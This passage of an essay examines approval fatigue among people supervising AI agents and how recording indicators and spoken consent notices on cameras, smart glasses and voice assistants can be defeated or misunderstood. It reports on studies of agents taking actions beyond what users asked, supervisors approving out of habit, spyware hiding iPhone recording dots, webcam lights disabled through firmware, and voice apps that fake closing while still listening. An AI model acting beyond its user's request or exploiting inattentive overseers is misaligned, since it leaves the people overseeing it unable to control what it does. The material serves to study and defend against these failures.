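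People may also approve more because they have changed strategy. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis of how people use Claude Code. New users let it run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This may work for code, which a programmer can often restore, but it works less well for data, because interrupting the agent can't recall an inbox it has already sent to another company.

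The same uncertainty affects the longest record of people checking agents' work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Across all reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Over that time, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so and the rest did not change. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over these months, so a general rise in leniency does not explain the change.

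Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. This inference is weak because careful reviewers would also comment less and approve more if the agents had started writing better code, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, and this holds whichever explanation is right. If the kitchen assistant's owner has approved 200 requests to read email, they may have done so only because they were busy, so the maker should not use those approvals as evidence of consent.

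### Fewer prompts and varied prompts

One possible remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the rest. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

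| Outcome | Every action (34 people) | AI model filters (44) | Own rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Assistant read the user's private messages | 35% | 43% | 54% |
| Assistant read the user's bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 49% |

Cutting the prompts by almost half did not help people block more unrequested actions, and those who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan can't explain this. People may have felt that they had already done the checking by writing a rule, but this is a guess. All three groups said they felt very much in control.

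The test provides little evidence about habituation, however. People who approved every action spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions, and nothing they approved had real consequences. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Cutting prompts from 18 to ten is also different from cutting them from several hundred to ten, which the experiment did not test.

What the remaining prompts are about may matter more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes having people approve the agent's plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of its plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. By Shannon's formula, a user's answer to a plan carries about 0.96 bits and an answer to a single request about 0.19. Users do engage with plans, though many rejections may be about how to do the job rather than its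 dangers. People also don't want the fewest possible checks. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred confirming steps along the way to inspecting only the finished result.

Another approach is to ask only when the agent tries to go beyond what the user has allowed. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a program called ConLeash that lets a user allow, for example, searches within one project folder. Later searches there go ahead silently, but an attempt to search the whole computer brings up a new prompt. On recorded agent sessions, ConLeash let through 98.3 percent of harmless actions and caught 99.4 percent of those that went beyond the user's permission. Of 16 people who tried it, 15 preferred it to the usual choice between "allow once" and "always allow". This doesn't show that they read the rarer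 prompts more carefully, but each prompt did signal a change in what the agent was trying to do.

None of these studies varied the appearance of an agent's prompts, so the phone experiment remains the closest evidence. If the odds of refusing kept falling at the rates it measured, someone who started by rejecting 87 percent of risky requests would reject only half after roughly 70 fixed prompts or 160 varied ones. This crude extrapolation ignores overnight recovery, but a busy user of an agent could see more than 160 prompts in a day. Novelty may also wear off. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested on-screen warnings about chatbot risks, concludes that only longer use in the field can show whether such warnings keep people's attention.

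Anthropic's answer is to have software approve most actions. Software doesn't become less attentive with repetition, and its check caught many more dangerous commands than the testers did. But users are less informed under this approach, because an action that the software approves produces no prompt and the user may never learn which files the agent opened.

Makers that still use prompts can at least test whether anyone reads them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's work to see if its supervisor catches them, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. The maker of the kitchen assistant could occasionally show a fake request to forward the owner's inbox to a stranger and count how many owners approve it.

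## How indicators are disabled, covered or faked

A recording light can be wrong, so it can mislead even someone who still looks at it after years of living with it. Indicator spoofing means making an indicator show a false status, either by suppressing a real signal or by imitating one. Spyware has hidden the recording dots on iPhones, and in 2026 owners of Meta's smart glasses paid strangers to remove the recording light.

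A dinner guest who sees a dark ring on the kitchen assistant and concludes that the camera is off is making four assumptions. The maker must have designed the ring to glow for every use of the camera that the guest cares about. The software must switch it on each time. The owner must have left it intact and uncovered, and no intruder can have taken over the device. The owner makes most of the same assumptions but knows whether the ring is taped over. Smart glasses put bystanders at a greater disadvantage, because the wearer controls the light and is also the person they want a warning about.

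### Four ways to build an indicator

Designs differ in which of these parties can make the signal false. The firmware in the second row is the low-level software that runs on a component such as a camera.

| Design | What makes the signal true | What can make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Icon drawn by software | The operating system draws it whenever an app uses the sensor | Anything that takes over the operating system |
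| Light run by firmware | The camera's firmware switches it on | Anyone who can replace the firmware |
| Light with an interlock | A circuit links the light to the sensor | A flaw in the circuit, or a person who covers the light |
| Physical shutter | A solid cover blocks the lens | Very little while it is closed, but people forget to close it |

Since 2020, iPhones have shown a green dot on screen when an app uses the camera and an orange one when it uses only the microphone. Apps can't suppress the dots, because the operating system draws them. In *How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators*, Avraham and Ke (2026) analysed samples of Predator, a commercial spyware product. Predator intercepts the phone's internal reports of camera and microphone activity before they reach the software that draws the screen, so neither dot appears. The phone otherwise works normally.

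Predator can do this only on a phone it has fully taken over. The dots therefore still guard well against ordinary apps that misuse the microphone, but they fail once an intruder controls the system that draws them. The Record's *Research*, a news report on the analysis, links Predator to the surveillance of politicians and activists around the world, so the people most likely to face this failure also have the most to lose from it. Avraham and Ke also recount a 2022 demonstration in which malware faked a phone's shutdown. Someone who tried to turn off their phone before a private conversation would have seen a black screen while the camera and microphone stayed on.

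A light next to the lens is still under software control if firmware switches it on, even though it looks more trustworthy than a dot on a screen. In *Webcam spying without turning on the LED*, Cluley describes how researchers writing on the Errata Security blog altered the firmware of a Dell laptop's webcam so that its light stayed off. They expected the same approach to work on any Windows laptop of the time, although an attacker would have needed different firmware for each kind of webcam chip.

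### The MacBook camera

Apple used a stronger design in its computers until about 2008. The webcam's light was wired to the signal that put the image sensor on standby, so the light came on when the sensor ran and went out when it stopped sending pictures. Since one signal controlled both, the firmware should have had no way to turn off the light without also stopping the camera.

*iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2013) showed that a program could run the camera in some Apple computers while its indicator light stayed off. The light was controlled by the standby signal sent to the camera's sensor, but the sensor had a setting that made it ignore that signal. An ordinary program, without administrator rights, could alter the camera's firmware to use that setting. To be reliable for bystanders, the light would have to depend on whether the sensor was actually running.

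Brocker and Checkoway showed this only for the first generation of Apple's built-in webcams. Charlie Miller, a security researcher whom Cluley quotes, thought an attack on newer Apple cameras might be possible with enough work, depending on how well Apple had secured the hardware.

One reader of Cluley's article asked why webcam lights weren't wired to the camera's power, so that neither could be on without the other. That would remove the flaw in the MacBook design, because no setting could turn on the camera without the light. A true interlock must also stop the camera if the light breaks, because otherwise the camera can keep running with no light to show it. Even then, the circuit can't detect tape over the light, because a covered light draws power as usual. A maker who wants to detect covers needs a separate sensor to check whether light is getting out.

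The light on the same cameras has also exposed surveillance. At the start of the 2008 school year, the Lower Merion School District gave each of its students a MacBook with software that let officials take pictures remotely through the webcam. They took more than 30,000 over the next 18 months. According to Brocker and Checkoway, the first sign of this was the green light, which came on briefly with every picture, and some teachers were concerned enough to cover their own webcams. An attacker could have disabled the light on these laptops, but nobody had interfered with it, so it worked. It did not stop officials from taking the pictures.

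### Shutters and covers

A manual shutter works only if someone remembers to close it. *Smart Webcam Cover* (Do, Park and colleagues) surveyed 200 Americans who cover their laptop webcams, and 61.5 percent could recall a specific recent time when they had forgotten to. The true share is probably higher, because some people may have forgotten without ever noticing.

Do and colleagues designed a self-closing webcam cover, a thin film over the lens that turns opaque whenever the camera's light is off. Spyware that recorded with the light off would capture only the film, so the cover is in effect an external interlock between the light and the camera. But the first version also opened automatically when the light came on, so an intruder who could control the light could open the cover. In the final version, the film still closes automatically, but a person has to press a button to open it.

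Twenty people who already used webcam covers trusted this design more than a manual cover to be closed when they wanted it closed. However, they had seen it only on video and would have had to trust that it was opaque. Do and colleagues acknowledge that people who cover a lens by hand are convinced it is covered because they did it themselves.

For a microphone, the nearest equivalent is a switch that physically cuts it off. Europa Press' *Meta patenta un interruptor físico para desactivar las cámaras y micrófonos* (August 2026) reported on a Meta patent for smart glasses with a physical switch that disables cameras and microphones at the chip level. The patent does not guarantee a product. The switch would mainly reassure the wearer, since a bystander would have to see its position from a distance and trust that it worked.

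### Lookalike voice apps

Spoken cues can be faked too. Smart speakers run other companies' voice apps, which people open by saying the app's name. A malicious developer can publish an app whose name sounds almost like a well-known one, such as "Capital Won" for the bank Capital One, so that the speaker may open the wrong app. An app that is already running can also say goodbye, as though it had closed, and keep listening. Security researchers demonstrated both tricks on Amazon's and Google's assistants in the late 2010s.

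On a phone, a user can at least compare logos. On a speaker, the real bank's app and an impostor may use the same voice, because the assistant reads out whatever text the app supplies, so the user may not be able to tell who is speaking. This can happen even when the microphone and light work properly and the impostor tells the truth about recording.

The fake goodbye shows why it helps to have two signals that different parties control. An outside developer writes the app's words but doesn't control the speaker's light. After an app pretends to close, the Echo's light should still be glowing because the speaker is still sending sound to Amazon. Someone who looked at the speaker could notice the contradiction, but people who believe the goodbye have little reason to look.

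### Camera glasses in 2026

Spyware and fake apps come from outsiders, but the person most likely to interfere with the light on camera glasses is the customer. During 2026, the makers had to keep strengthening the light against tampering.

Meta's glasses have had a recording light since the first model in 2021. The second generation has a larger light, 2 millimetres instead of 0.9, which blinks, and the glasses block photos and videos if something covers it. *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have A Huge Privacy Problem, Thanks To Modders* (Bradley, 2026) describes an investigation by the journalist Joanna Stern into people who remove the light for a fee. Stern found advertisements for this service in 30 American states. One man who altered her glasses told her that eight or nine people had contacted him in a single day. From a few feet away, the altered glasses looked almost the same as new ones.

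The customers' reasons varied. Stern spoke to a protester who wanted to film immigration officers without being spotted, and Bradley notes that other wearers had secretly filmed themselves approaching women. Meta told Stern that it had deleted thousands of advertisements for the service, but Bradley quickly found several still active on Meta's Facebook Marketplace.

In July, Meta (2026) announced an update that disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has altered or destroyed the light. Before that, the glasses guarded against a covered light but could miss one that had been removed. Meta also said it removes listings for services that tamper with the light, can ban the accounts behind them and takes legal action against sellers. According to the same page, the light has no off switch, and a sound loud enough for people at a distance to hear would not be practical.

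In late August, Meta closed another gap by making its smart glasses' camera stop if someone covers the recording light partway through. According to Schenck (2026), in *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*, the glasses had checked for a covered light only at the start of a recording. The light therefore had to be visible when filming began but not while it continued, which is when most bystanders would have a chance to see it. Engadget's *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record* adds that a thriving market remained for cheap accessories that hide the light without the glasses detecting it.

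Meta's rivals announced similar protection before their glasses went on sale. Samsung (2026) said its glasses would have one light facing outward and another facing the wearer, would stop recording if something blocked the outer light, and would record only when someone was wearing them. Android Authority's *Here's how Samsung's smart glasses will keep perverts away (hopefully)* (2026) points out that the last feature would prevent people from leaving the glasses on a table to film a room, and calls for deeper hardware safeguards against alterations. The glasses were due in December, according to *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026).

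Google, whose Android XR software runs on Samsung's glasses, was slower to give details. In July, eWeek reported in *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* (2026) that Google had not said whether the glasses' light was tied directly to the camera sensor, run by firmware or dependent on the operating system. These designs offer very different guarantees, as the MacBook and the iPhone show. By November, Google had said that its glasses would block capture if someone covered or tampered with the light. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, calls this a design intention and advises organisations to test it before allowing the glasses near sensitive material.

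Google's plans also rely on rules. Wearers must agree not to cover the light or record people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks the terms. Its app store bans apps that change how the light behaves. Google can enforce these rules only when it finds out about a violation, which is hard when the violation is meant to keep people from noticing.

Meta delivered both fixes as software updates, and it can change the software again. The fixes make it harder for customers to mislead people with the light, but bystanders still depend on Meta to keep the checks in place and decide when the light should be on.

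### Lights that stay dark by design

A working recording light can stay off while the camera is in use. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) explains that the light on the company's glasses comes on when a wearer takes photos or videos to keep, or streams them. It stays off for many AI features that also use the camera, such as translating a menu. For those features, Meta says it takes other steps, such as removing key identifying information. The first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, are an exception because their hardware turns on the light whenever the camera is used.

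Meta's reason for not blinking the light through every exchange with the AI is that people might get used to it and miss the moments when someone was saving a video of them. The concern is reasonable, but an unlit light then means "nobody is saving a picture to their gallery" instead of "the camera is off", and few bystanders are likely to know that.

This matters little to a bystander who minds only that a stranger might post their picture, but one who objects to a company's software examining them gets no signal. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that contractors sometimes review material that wearers share with Meta AI, after it has been filtered to remove identifying information. The wearer may have agreed to this, but the bystanders in the picture probably haven't.

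The rule varies between AI features. According to an information sheet from the retailer Sunglass Hut, the light on Meta's glasses stays on throughout a "live AI" session, in which the glasses listen continuously, and goes off when the session pauses or ends. Google's rule is similar to Meta's. Its light comes on for photos and videos that go to the gallery, and when a wearer asks the assistant Gemini about a scene, the glasses are meant to obscure bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. Shaik (2026) reports in *Samsung's smart glasses take privacy seriously* that Samsung's light also comes on during video calls.

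Future glasses could record without turning on their indicator light. Quiroz-Gutierrez summarises a *Financial Times* report, from the same week as Meta's July update, that the company was testing "super-sensing" glasses. These would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that wearers could later ask an AI about what they had seen or heard. Executives had discussed leaving the light off while the glasses recorded. The plans could still change, neither Meta nor the wearer would have access to the raw recordings, and Meta doesn't comment on prototypes. If Meta did sell glasses that worked this way, a wearer could record a whole dinner party with the light off, without having to tamper with it.

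### What a dark light tells a bystander

A bystander who sees no light can work out how likely it is that a wearer is recording. Suppose that 10 percent of the people wearing camera glasses in a café are recording, and that a light never comes on by mistake. Let *r* be the share who are recording and *d* the share of recordings whose light the bystander sees. The chance that a wearer with no visible light is recording is

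r(1 − d) / (1 − rd)

The fraction is the number of recordings the bystander misses divided by the total number of wearers on whom the bystander sees no light.

| Situation | Share of recordings whose light is seen | Chance that a wearer is recording when no light is seen |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses have no light | 0% | 10% |
| Light always works and people always see it | 100% | 0% |
| Light always works and people notice it 45% of the time | 45% | 5.8% |
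| The same, but half of those recording defeat the light | 22.5% | 7.9% |

The 45 percent is based on the webcam experiment, where roughly that share of the people who worked on a laptop later picked the light from a list. The other figures are invented. With the 5 percent from the paper task instead, a working light would lower the chance only from 10 to 9.5 percent.

A light that people see is strong evidence of recording, because few people have a reason to fake one. This supports Meta's claim that bystanders can trust a lit light to mean that someone is capturing photos or video. Seeing no light should make a bystander only somewhat less suspicious, because people can miss a light that is on. It would prove that the camera was off only if the indicator were perfect.

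In the formula, *d* is the share of lights that work multiplied by the share of working lights that people notice, so tampering and noticing matter equally. In the last row, stopping all tampering would have the same effect as doubling the share who notice. At more plausible rates of tampering, the effects would differ. If only 2 percent of those recording defeated the light, the chance would still round to 5.8 percent, and the updates of July and August would barely change it. Getting 90 percent of people to notice the light would cut the chance to 1.3 percent.

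But an average over all recordings understates the harm from tampering. In the last row, 10 of every 100 wearers are recording. Of these, 5 have disabled or covered the light, and about 2.75 have a working light that the bystander misses. Those 5 are half of the wearers recording but nearly two-thirds of those who go unnoticed. They are likely to include the people bystanders would most want to avoid, because someone filming a birthday cake has little reason to pay for an alteration.

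Lights that stay off by design affect the calculation in the same way as lights that someone has tampered with. If a bystander objects to any use of the camera, and half of all uses are AI features that don't turn on the light, the figure is again 7.9 percent.

### Whether a light that can be defeated is worse than none

A light that people trust too much can leave them worse off than no light at all. Suppose a man in a café will talk about a relative's illness only if he thinks the chance of being recorded is below 5 percent. If camera glasses had no lights, he would assume a 10 percent chance and keep quiet. If they had lights and he saw none lit, he would assume the chance was zero and talk, though it might be 7.9 percent. The light would reduce the risk from any one wearer, but he would be taking a risk he would otherwise have avoided.

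Misplaced trust in a webcam's light can also make other people doubt victims. Before the MacBook demonstration, a woman whom a hacker had photographed through her webcam said its light had never come on. Cluley admits he wondered at the time whether she had her facts right, because he was surprised that a webcam could take pictures with its light off.

Both harms require people to know about the light and trust it, and many don't yet. A bystander who doesn't recognise camera glasses can't be reassured by a dark light on them. The danger will therefore grow as the lights become familiar. A campaign that taught people to look for a light would help them notice recordings, but it could also produce more people like the man in the café unless it taught them that a dark light proves little.

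The argument for keeping an imperfect light is that most wearers won't bother to defeat it. A wearer with unaltered glasses can't decide on impulse to film somebody without a light coming on. They would have to find someone to alter the glasses or buy an accessory, and since July they have also risked the camera no longer working. Alex Himel, a Meta vice-president quoted by Engadget, says that only "a tiny minority" try to get around the protections and that the effort required shows they work, though he gives no figure for the minority. The effort does show that the light hinders people who want to film in secret, but some of them are still willing to pay to get around it.

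A light makes it easier to catch people who spy carelessly. Lower Merion's officials apparently had no plan for hiding the flashes that exposed them. Even Predator depends partly on its operators to hide the orange dot. Avraham and Ke found that its module for recording internet calls can't hide the dot itself, so the dot would stay visible if an operator started the module without first turning on the separate hiding function.

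Tampering also leaves evidence of intent. Someone caught filming strangers with unmodified glasses can say that they meant no harm and that the light was on for anyone to see. That excuse is much harder to make if they paid to have the light removed. Tampering gives a platform a clear reason to ban a seller, and lawmakers can define and prohibit it more easily than filming with bad intentions.

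## What a spoken disclosure can convey

A recording light can show that a camera is running, but a voice can also tell people who will see the footage and how long the maker will keep it. A spoken disclosure can also come just before a system collects data. Its main limit is that people will listen to only a few sentences. In an experiment with 343 people, those who heard a spoken request for data were less willing to accept it the more intrusive it was, so they took in at least some of the content. But the main studies of spoken notices asked people what they liked or how well they thought they had understood, and did not test what they knew afterwards.

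### Twenty words in eight seconds

People listening to a notice have to follow the speaker's pace and order, while readers can set their own pace and skip to the part that matters to them. Listeners also have nothing to look back at when the speaker stops. They are under pressure to answer a spoken question, because silence feels awkward in a conversation and a voice assistant waits only a few seconds for a reply.

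Speech is also slow. Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, cite research that found people remember speech best at about 180 words a minute. A relaxed speaker talks at about 150.

| Pace | Words in eight seconds | Time for a 4,000-word policy |
|---|---|---|
| Speech at 150 words a minute | 20 | 27 minutes |
| Speech at 180 words a minute | 24 | 22 minutes |
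| Silent reading at 250 words a minute | 33 | 16 minutes |

The privacy policy of NameDrop, the fictional social network, would take 52 minutes to read aloud at the slower pace. No assistant can recite a whole policy, so the assistant's maker has to choose a few facts for it to say.

A spoken disclosure of about twenty words can convey several facts if it is specific. The kitchen assistant could say, "I'm recording video. The maker keeps it for thirty days, and staff may watch it. Say 'stop' to turn it off." These 21 words take a little over eight seconds to say and cover the camera's state, storage, human review and a way to refuse. They leave out whether the maker trains AI models on the video, what the owner may do with it and which accounts the assistant can open.

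Speech reaches everyone within earshot, including a dinner guest who has never seen the privacy policy and isn't looking at the light ring. A guest who arrives ten minutes later would miss the spoken disclosure but could still see a light that stayed on. Speaking aloud can also expose private information. If the assistant asked at dinner whether it could send the owner's medical history to a fitness app, everyone at the table would learn that the owner had a medical history to share.

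### How Alexa asks for consent

Amazon's Alexa assistant runs voice apps, called skills, made by outside developers. To get a user's name or address, a skill used to send a request to the user's phone. In 2021 Amazon introduced "voice-forward consent", which lets people approve such requests aloud. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) goes through a sample conversation from Amazon's developer guide in which somebody orders a taxi.

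The user opens a skill called Ride Hailer and gives a destination. The skill says it needs the user's name, location and mobile number to find a ride. Alexa's own software then asks the user for permission to let Ride Hailer access them, and lists the valid answers, "I approve" and "no". Once the user approves, the skill announces the fare and waiting time and offers to book the ride.

The explanation and question total 43 words, or about 17 seconds of speech. The user hears the request before any data is sent, which is an advantage over most written policies. But the user has to give a phone number to learn the price of the ride.

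Seymour and colleagues object first to the time pressure. If Alexa hears nothing for eight seconds, it asks again, so users learn to answer within that time. By then they have already opened the skill and stated a destination, and refusing will probably end the conversation. Many will approve just to avoid starting again with another taxi service.

Their second objection is that the request contains too little information. It includes the name of the skill and the types of data, but not the company that made the skill. Only the skill explains what the data is for, and its explanation may be inaccurate. It is also unclear whether the permission covers one person's details or the whole Amazon account.

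Withdrawing consent was harder than giving it. Users could give approval by voice but had to find a setting in the phone app to withdraw it, and Alexa did not tell them this. Users who gave permission in the app at least saw a list of permissions there and knew where to return.

Alexa and the skills spoke in the same voice, so a dishonest skill could imitate the whole consent exchange without involving Alexa, much as lookalike voice apps can fake a goodbye.

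The objections about content, withdrawal and voice describe how the feature worked in 2022, and anyone could check them by using it. The claim about pressure is a prediction about behaviour that Seymour and colleagues didn't test on users. They support it with smartphone research, which found that people are more likely to grant a request that appears in the middle of a task, especially when the app justifies it poorly or not at all.

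They propose removing the time limit, letting people withdraw consent by voice, and pointing them to fuller information in the phone app. An assistant could also check weeks later whether the user still agrees. These changes would not ensure that the right person answers, since a dinner guest could say "I approve" instead of the owner. Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, note that a phone can usually identify its user because its owner has unlocked it, whereas a speaker has to recognise a voice, and earlier research found high error rates.

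### What a panel of experts agreed on

For that 2023 paper, Seymour and colleagues ran a Delphi study on what spoken consent should include. In a Delphi study, experts rate statements anonymously, see how the others voted and why, and may then change their ratings. The eight panel members were five researchers (one a PhD student), a privacy consultant, a policy officer and a specialist in business development for security. None practised law, though they had considerable experience of privacy law.

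The researchers drew 41 statements from European data protection law, academic papers and university guidance on oral consent. The experts scored each statement from one to five on relevance, how easily a platform could act on it, and how usable it would be for ordinary people.

Seven statements scored highly on all three. The experts agreed that a spoken request should tell people how to withdraw consent and whether the skill will track them. The request should be clearly distinct from the skill's own speech, for example by using a different voice. People should have to give a clear yes and should be able to cancel it with a voice command. The experts also agreed that platforms should require every skill that uses spoken consent to publish a privacy policy, and should regularly check that the links to these policies still work.

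The threshold for agreement was fairly low. A statement needed a median score of at least 4.5, but the middle half of the scores could span up to two points on a five-point scale. Because eight people scored the statements, the list is better evidence of what specialists consider reasonable than of what would work in people's homes.

Most of these requirements would take little time to meet in speech. Alexa could add to the taxi request, "It will not track you elsewhere. Say 'remove Ride Hailer' to withdraw." Those 12 words take about five seconds to say.

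The experts disagreed about how much else to include. They agreed that the purpose of collecting the data was relevant, but not on whether users needed to hear it every time. They had similar doubts about the types of data and how long a company keeps them. They were also split on naming the company legally responsible for the data. People need its name to make a complaint, but one expert doubted that it would mean anything to most users, and the policy officer thought it more useful in writing. For ordinary data, the policy officer would only direct people to the privacy policy. That is efficient, but few listeners open it.

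Most of the panel saw little point in asking users to renew their consent at regular intervals, and one member warned that doing so would lead to fatigue and inattention. They preferred to let people set general rules in advance, but doubted that a blanket rule could count as consent to a specific use.

The panel objected that a question can mislead people even if every word in it is accurate. If a company would collect the data whatever the user answered, asking for permission suggests a choice that does not exist. Seymour and colleagues recommend a plain announcement when a service cannot work without the data, as when a taxi company needs a pick-up address, and a question only when the user can refuse and still use the service. This would also leave people with fewer questions to answer.

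### Which spoken notices people prefer

An Alexa skill can avoid the permission system by asking for information in conversation. In *Privacy by Voice*, Sabir, S.B. and colleagues (2026) designed notices for these requests after interviewing 21 Alexa users. About half had not known that skills came from other companies. Most wanted a warning before they gave out information aloud. One thought it should cover who wants the information and why, then ask for confirmation.

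The researchers then made 20 versions of a notice for a skill that keeps a to-do list. In half of them, the skill asked for a phone number so that it could text reminders, and in the other half it asked for a home address to "complete the profile", which it did not need for the task. After a short tone, Alexa announced that the skill would request some personal information, which would go to its third-party developers. The notice took about ten seconds. The versions differed in whose voice gave the notice, whether it came before or after the request, whether it waited for permission, and whether a message also appeared on the user's phone.

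Sabir and colleagues showed videos of these conversations to 160 voice assistant owners. Each person watched five versions and rated, from one to five, how much they would like Alexa to adopt each. These are the average ratings for the notices without a phone message.

| Notice | Skill needs the phone number | Skill doesn't need the address |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request, in Alexa's voice, waits for permission | 3.93 | 3.93 |
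| Before the request, in Alexa's voice, only informs | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| After the request, in Alexa's voice, only informs | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Before the request, in another voice, waits for permission | 3.33 | 3.30 |
| Before the request, in another voice, only informs | 2.62 | 3.25 |
| After the request, in another voice, only informs | 2.51 | 2.60 |

People clearly preferred Alexa's usual voice and wanted the notice before the request. Sabir and colleagues also recommend interactive notices, which wait for the user's permission, but the evidence for these is weaker. Waiting for permission had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for timing and the phone message, and when the skill needed the data, the most popular notice informed people without asking permission. A notice that waits for permission has to come before the data is sent, so the study could not fully separate the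 effect of waiting from the effect of timing.

Participants rated how much they liked each notice and how inconvenient it was. The researchers also asked what the skill had said at the start of the video, but only to check that people were paying attention. The study did not measure comprehension, so the ratings show which notices users would put up with but not which ones would inform them better.

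Some of the notice's vagueness was avoidable. One participant suggested that Alexa should specify that the developers would receive a home address. Replacing "some personal information" with "your home address" would not make the notice longer.

The notices lengthened the conversation from 38 seconds to an average of 54. Sixty-three participants wanted a notice only the first time they used a skill, 60 wanted one whenever a skill asked for personal information, and 31 wanted one occasionally. A notice only on first use would not help a visitor who uses the speaker a month later, but people may stop paying attention to a notice they hear every time. One interviewee predicted that people would start ignoring frequent warnings, as they do with terms and conditions.

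### Whether people know who is asking

The ratings also show a conflict between the expert panel, which wanted consent requests to sound different from skills, and users, who disliked hearing notices in an unfamiliar voice. The experts had a good reason for wanting a distinct sound, because many people don't realise that a skill belongs to somebody else.

Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Really Know Alexa?*, surveyed 124 American Alexa users in 2020. Over two-thirds considered skills safe because they thought the skills belonged to Amazon or Alexa. When asked who had requested a skill's permissions, 71 percent answered Amazon or Alexa, and nobody chose the correct answer, the skill itself. In a separate experiment, 20 of 28 people who installed real skills did not realise that Amazon neither owned nor managed them. One explained that the request must have come from Amazon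 because Amazon sold the Echo and the skill came from its website.

Amazon has since changed its permission screens, but the confusion remains. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues, 2026), five older adults who were becoming experienced users of a voice assistant still found it hard to tell its built-in features from other companies' apps, and did not know who could access their data.

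Text alone doesn't prevent this mistake, since the people Zhang and colleagues studied had installed skills through a website or a phone app. Well-designed text does help with other things. When Zhang and colleagues showed people pages for linking an outside account to Alexa, 32 of 36 correctly understood Amazon's page, but only 11 of 38 understood Best Buy's. A spoken notice could also be misunderstood. Alexa's warning that data will go to "third-party developers" means little to someone who thinks skills are part of Alexa. "Ride Hailer is not part of Amazon" would be clearer and takes under three seconds to say.

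Zhang and colleagues suggest that Alexa might use a different voice or accent for speech from skills. Alexa could then keep its usual voice for notices, which would satisfy both the experts and the users. One person Sabir and colleagues interviewed called separate voices for skills "a very natural way to let people know that it's someone else". In the videos, the skill spoke in Alexa's voice and the notice in a new one, so the low ratings don't count against this design. However, Seymour and colleagues warn that people may treat each voice as a separate assistant.

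### What listeners take in

Leschanowsky and colleagues compared spoken and written permission requests. They asked 343 people in the United Kingdom to consider an invented voice app for taxis, fitness or recipes. Each person read or heard one request, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to accept it.

The requests had three levels of intrusiveness. The mildest asked for something like an address and a first name, to be used only for that service, shared with nobody and deleted after the conversation. The most intrusive asked for details such as a credit card or medical history, which the company could use for anything it thought helpful, share worldwide and keep for ten years.

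Acceptance fell at each step up in intrusiveness among both listeners and readers. Their caution therefore depended on what the app would do with the data, as it should with a good notice. One participant who received the most intrusive request found the information "sufficient for me personally to not wish to use the app".

The spoken request was easier to take in during the test than it would be in a kitchen. Participants were concentrating on it and could replay it as often as they liked, with no time limit, whereas someone with wet hands and a pot boiling over would hear it only once.

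At the middle level of intrusiveness, people were less willing to accept the request when they heard it than when they read it. The differences at the other levels were not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, though with fewer than 60 people in each group they could have missed a modest one. If speech makes people more cautious, that counts against the idea that spoken requests pressure people into consenting. But the experiment left out the eight-second limit and the half-finished taxi booking, the main reasons Seymour and colleagues expected pressure.

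Listeners and readers rated their own understanding about equally, but their written comments suggest that some were overconfident. Even at the mildest level, where the request stated that the app would delete the data after the conversation, people in both groups asked how long the app would keep it. At the higher levels, some listeners wanted a written version or a link to more information, which suggests that speech works better as a summary of a written disclosure than as a replacement for one.

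A quiz would better measure what people understand from a spoken disclosure. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a learning app's policy in one of six ways, then answered six questions about it before deciding whether to consent. Only those who got at least five right counted as having understood. Researchers could give the same quiz to people who had heard a summary of the policy, ideally only once and while doing something else.

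Leschanowsky and colleagues also tested whether the delivery of a request could influence people when its words stayed the same. In a second experiment, with 594 people, a synthetic voice asked them to choose "Decline or Accept", and the researchers altered the speed of one of the two words. They expected that saying one option faster would push people towards the other, but the changes shifted people towards accepting, so the effect was harder to control than predicted. A company could use this technique without it showing in a transcript, so outsiders checking a spoken policy would need the audio.

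### Recorded calls and chimes

Many companies open phone calls by announcing that they may record the conversation. This is probably the spoken disclosure people know best, and it avoids some of the problems of disclosure by a voice assistant in a kitchen. The caller is already listening, nobody is likely to walk in halfway through, and the announcement comes before anyone has revealed anything private.

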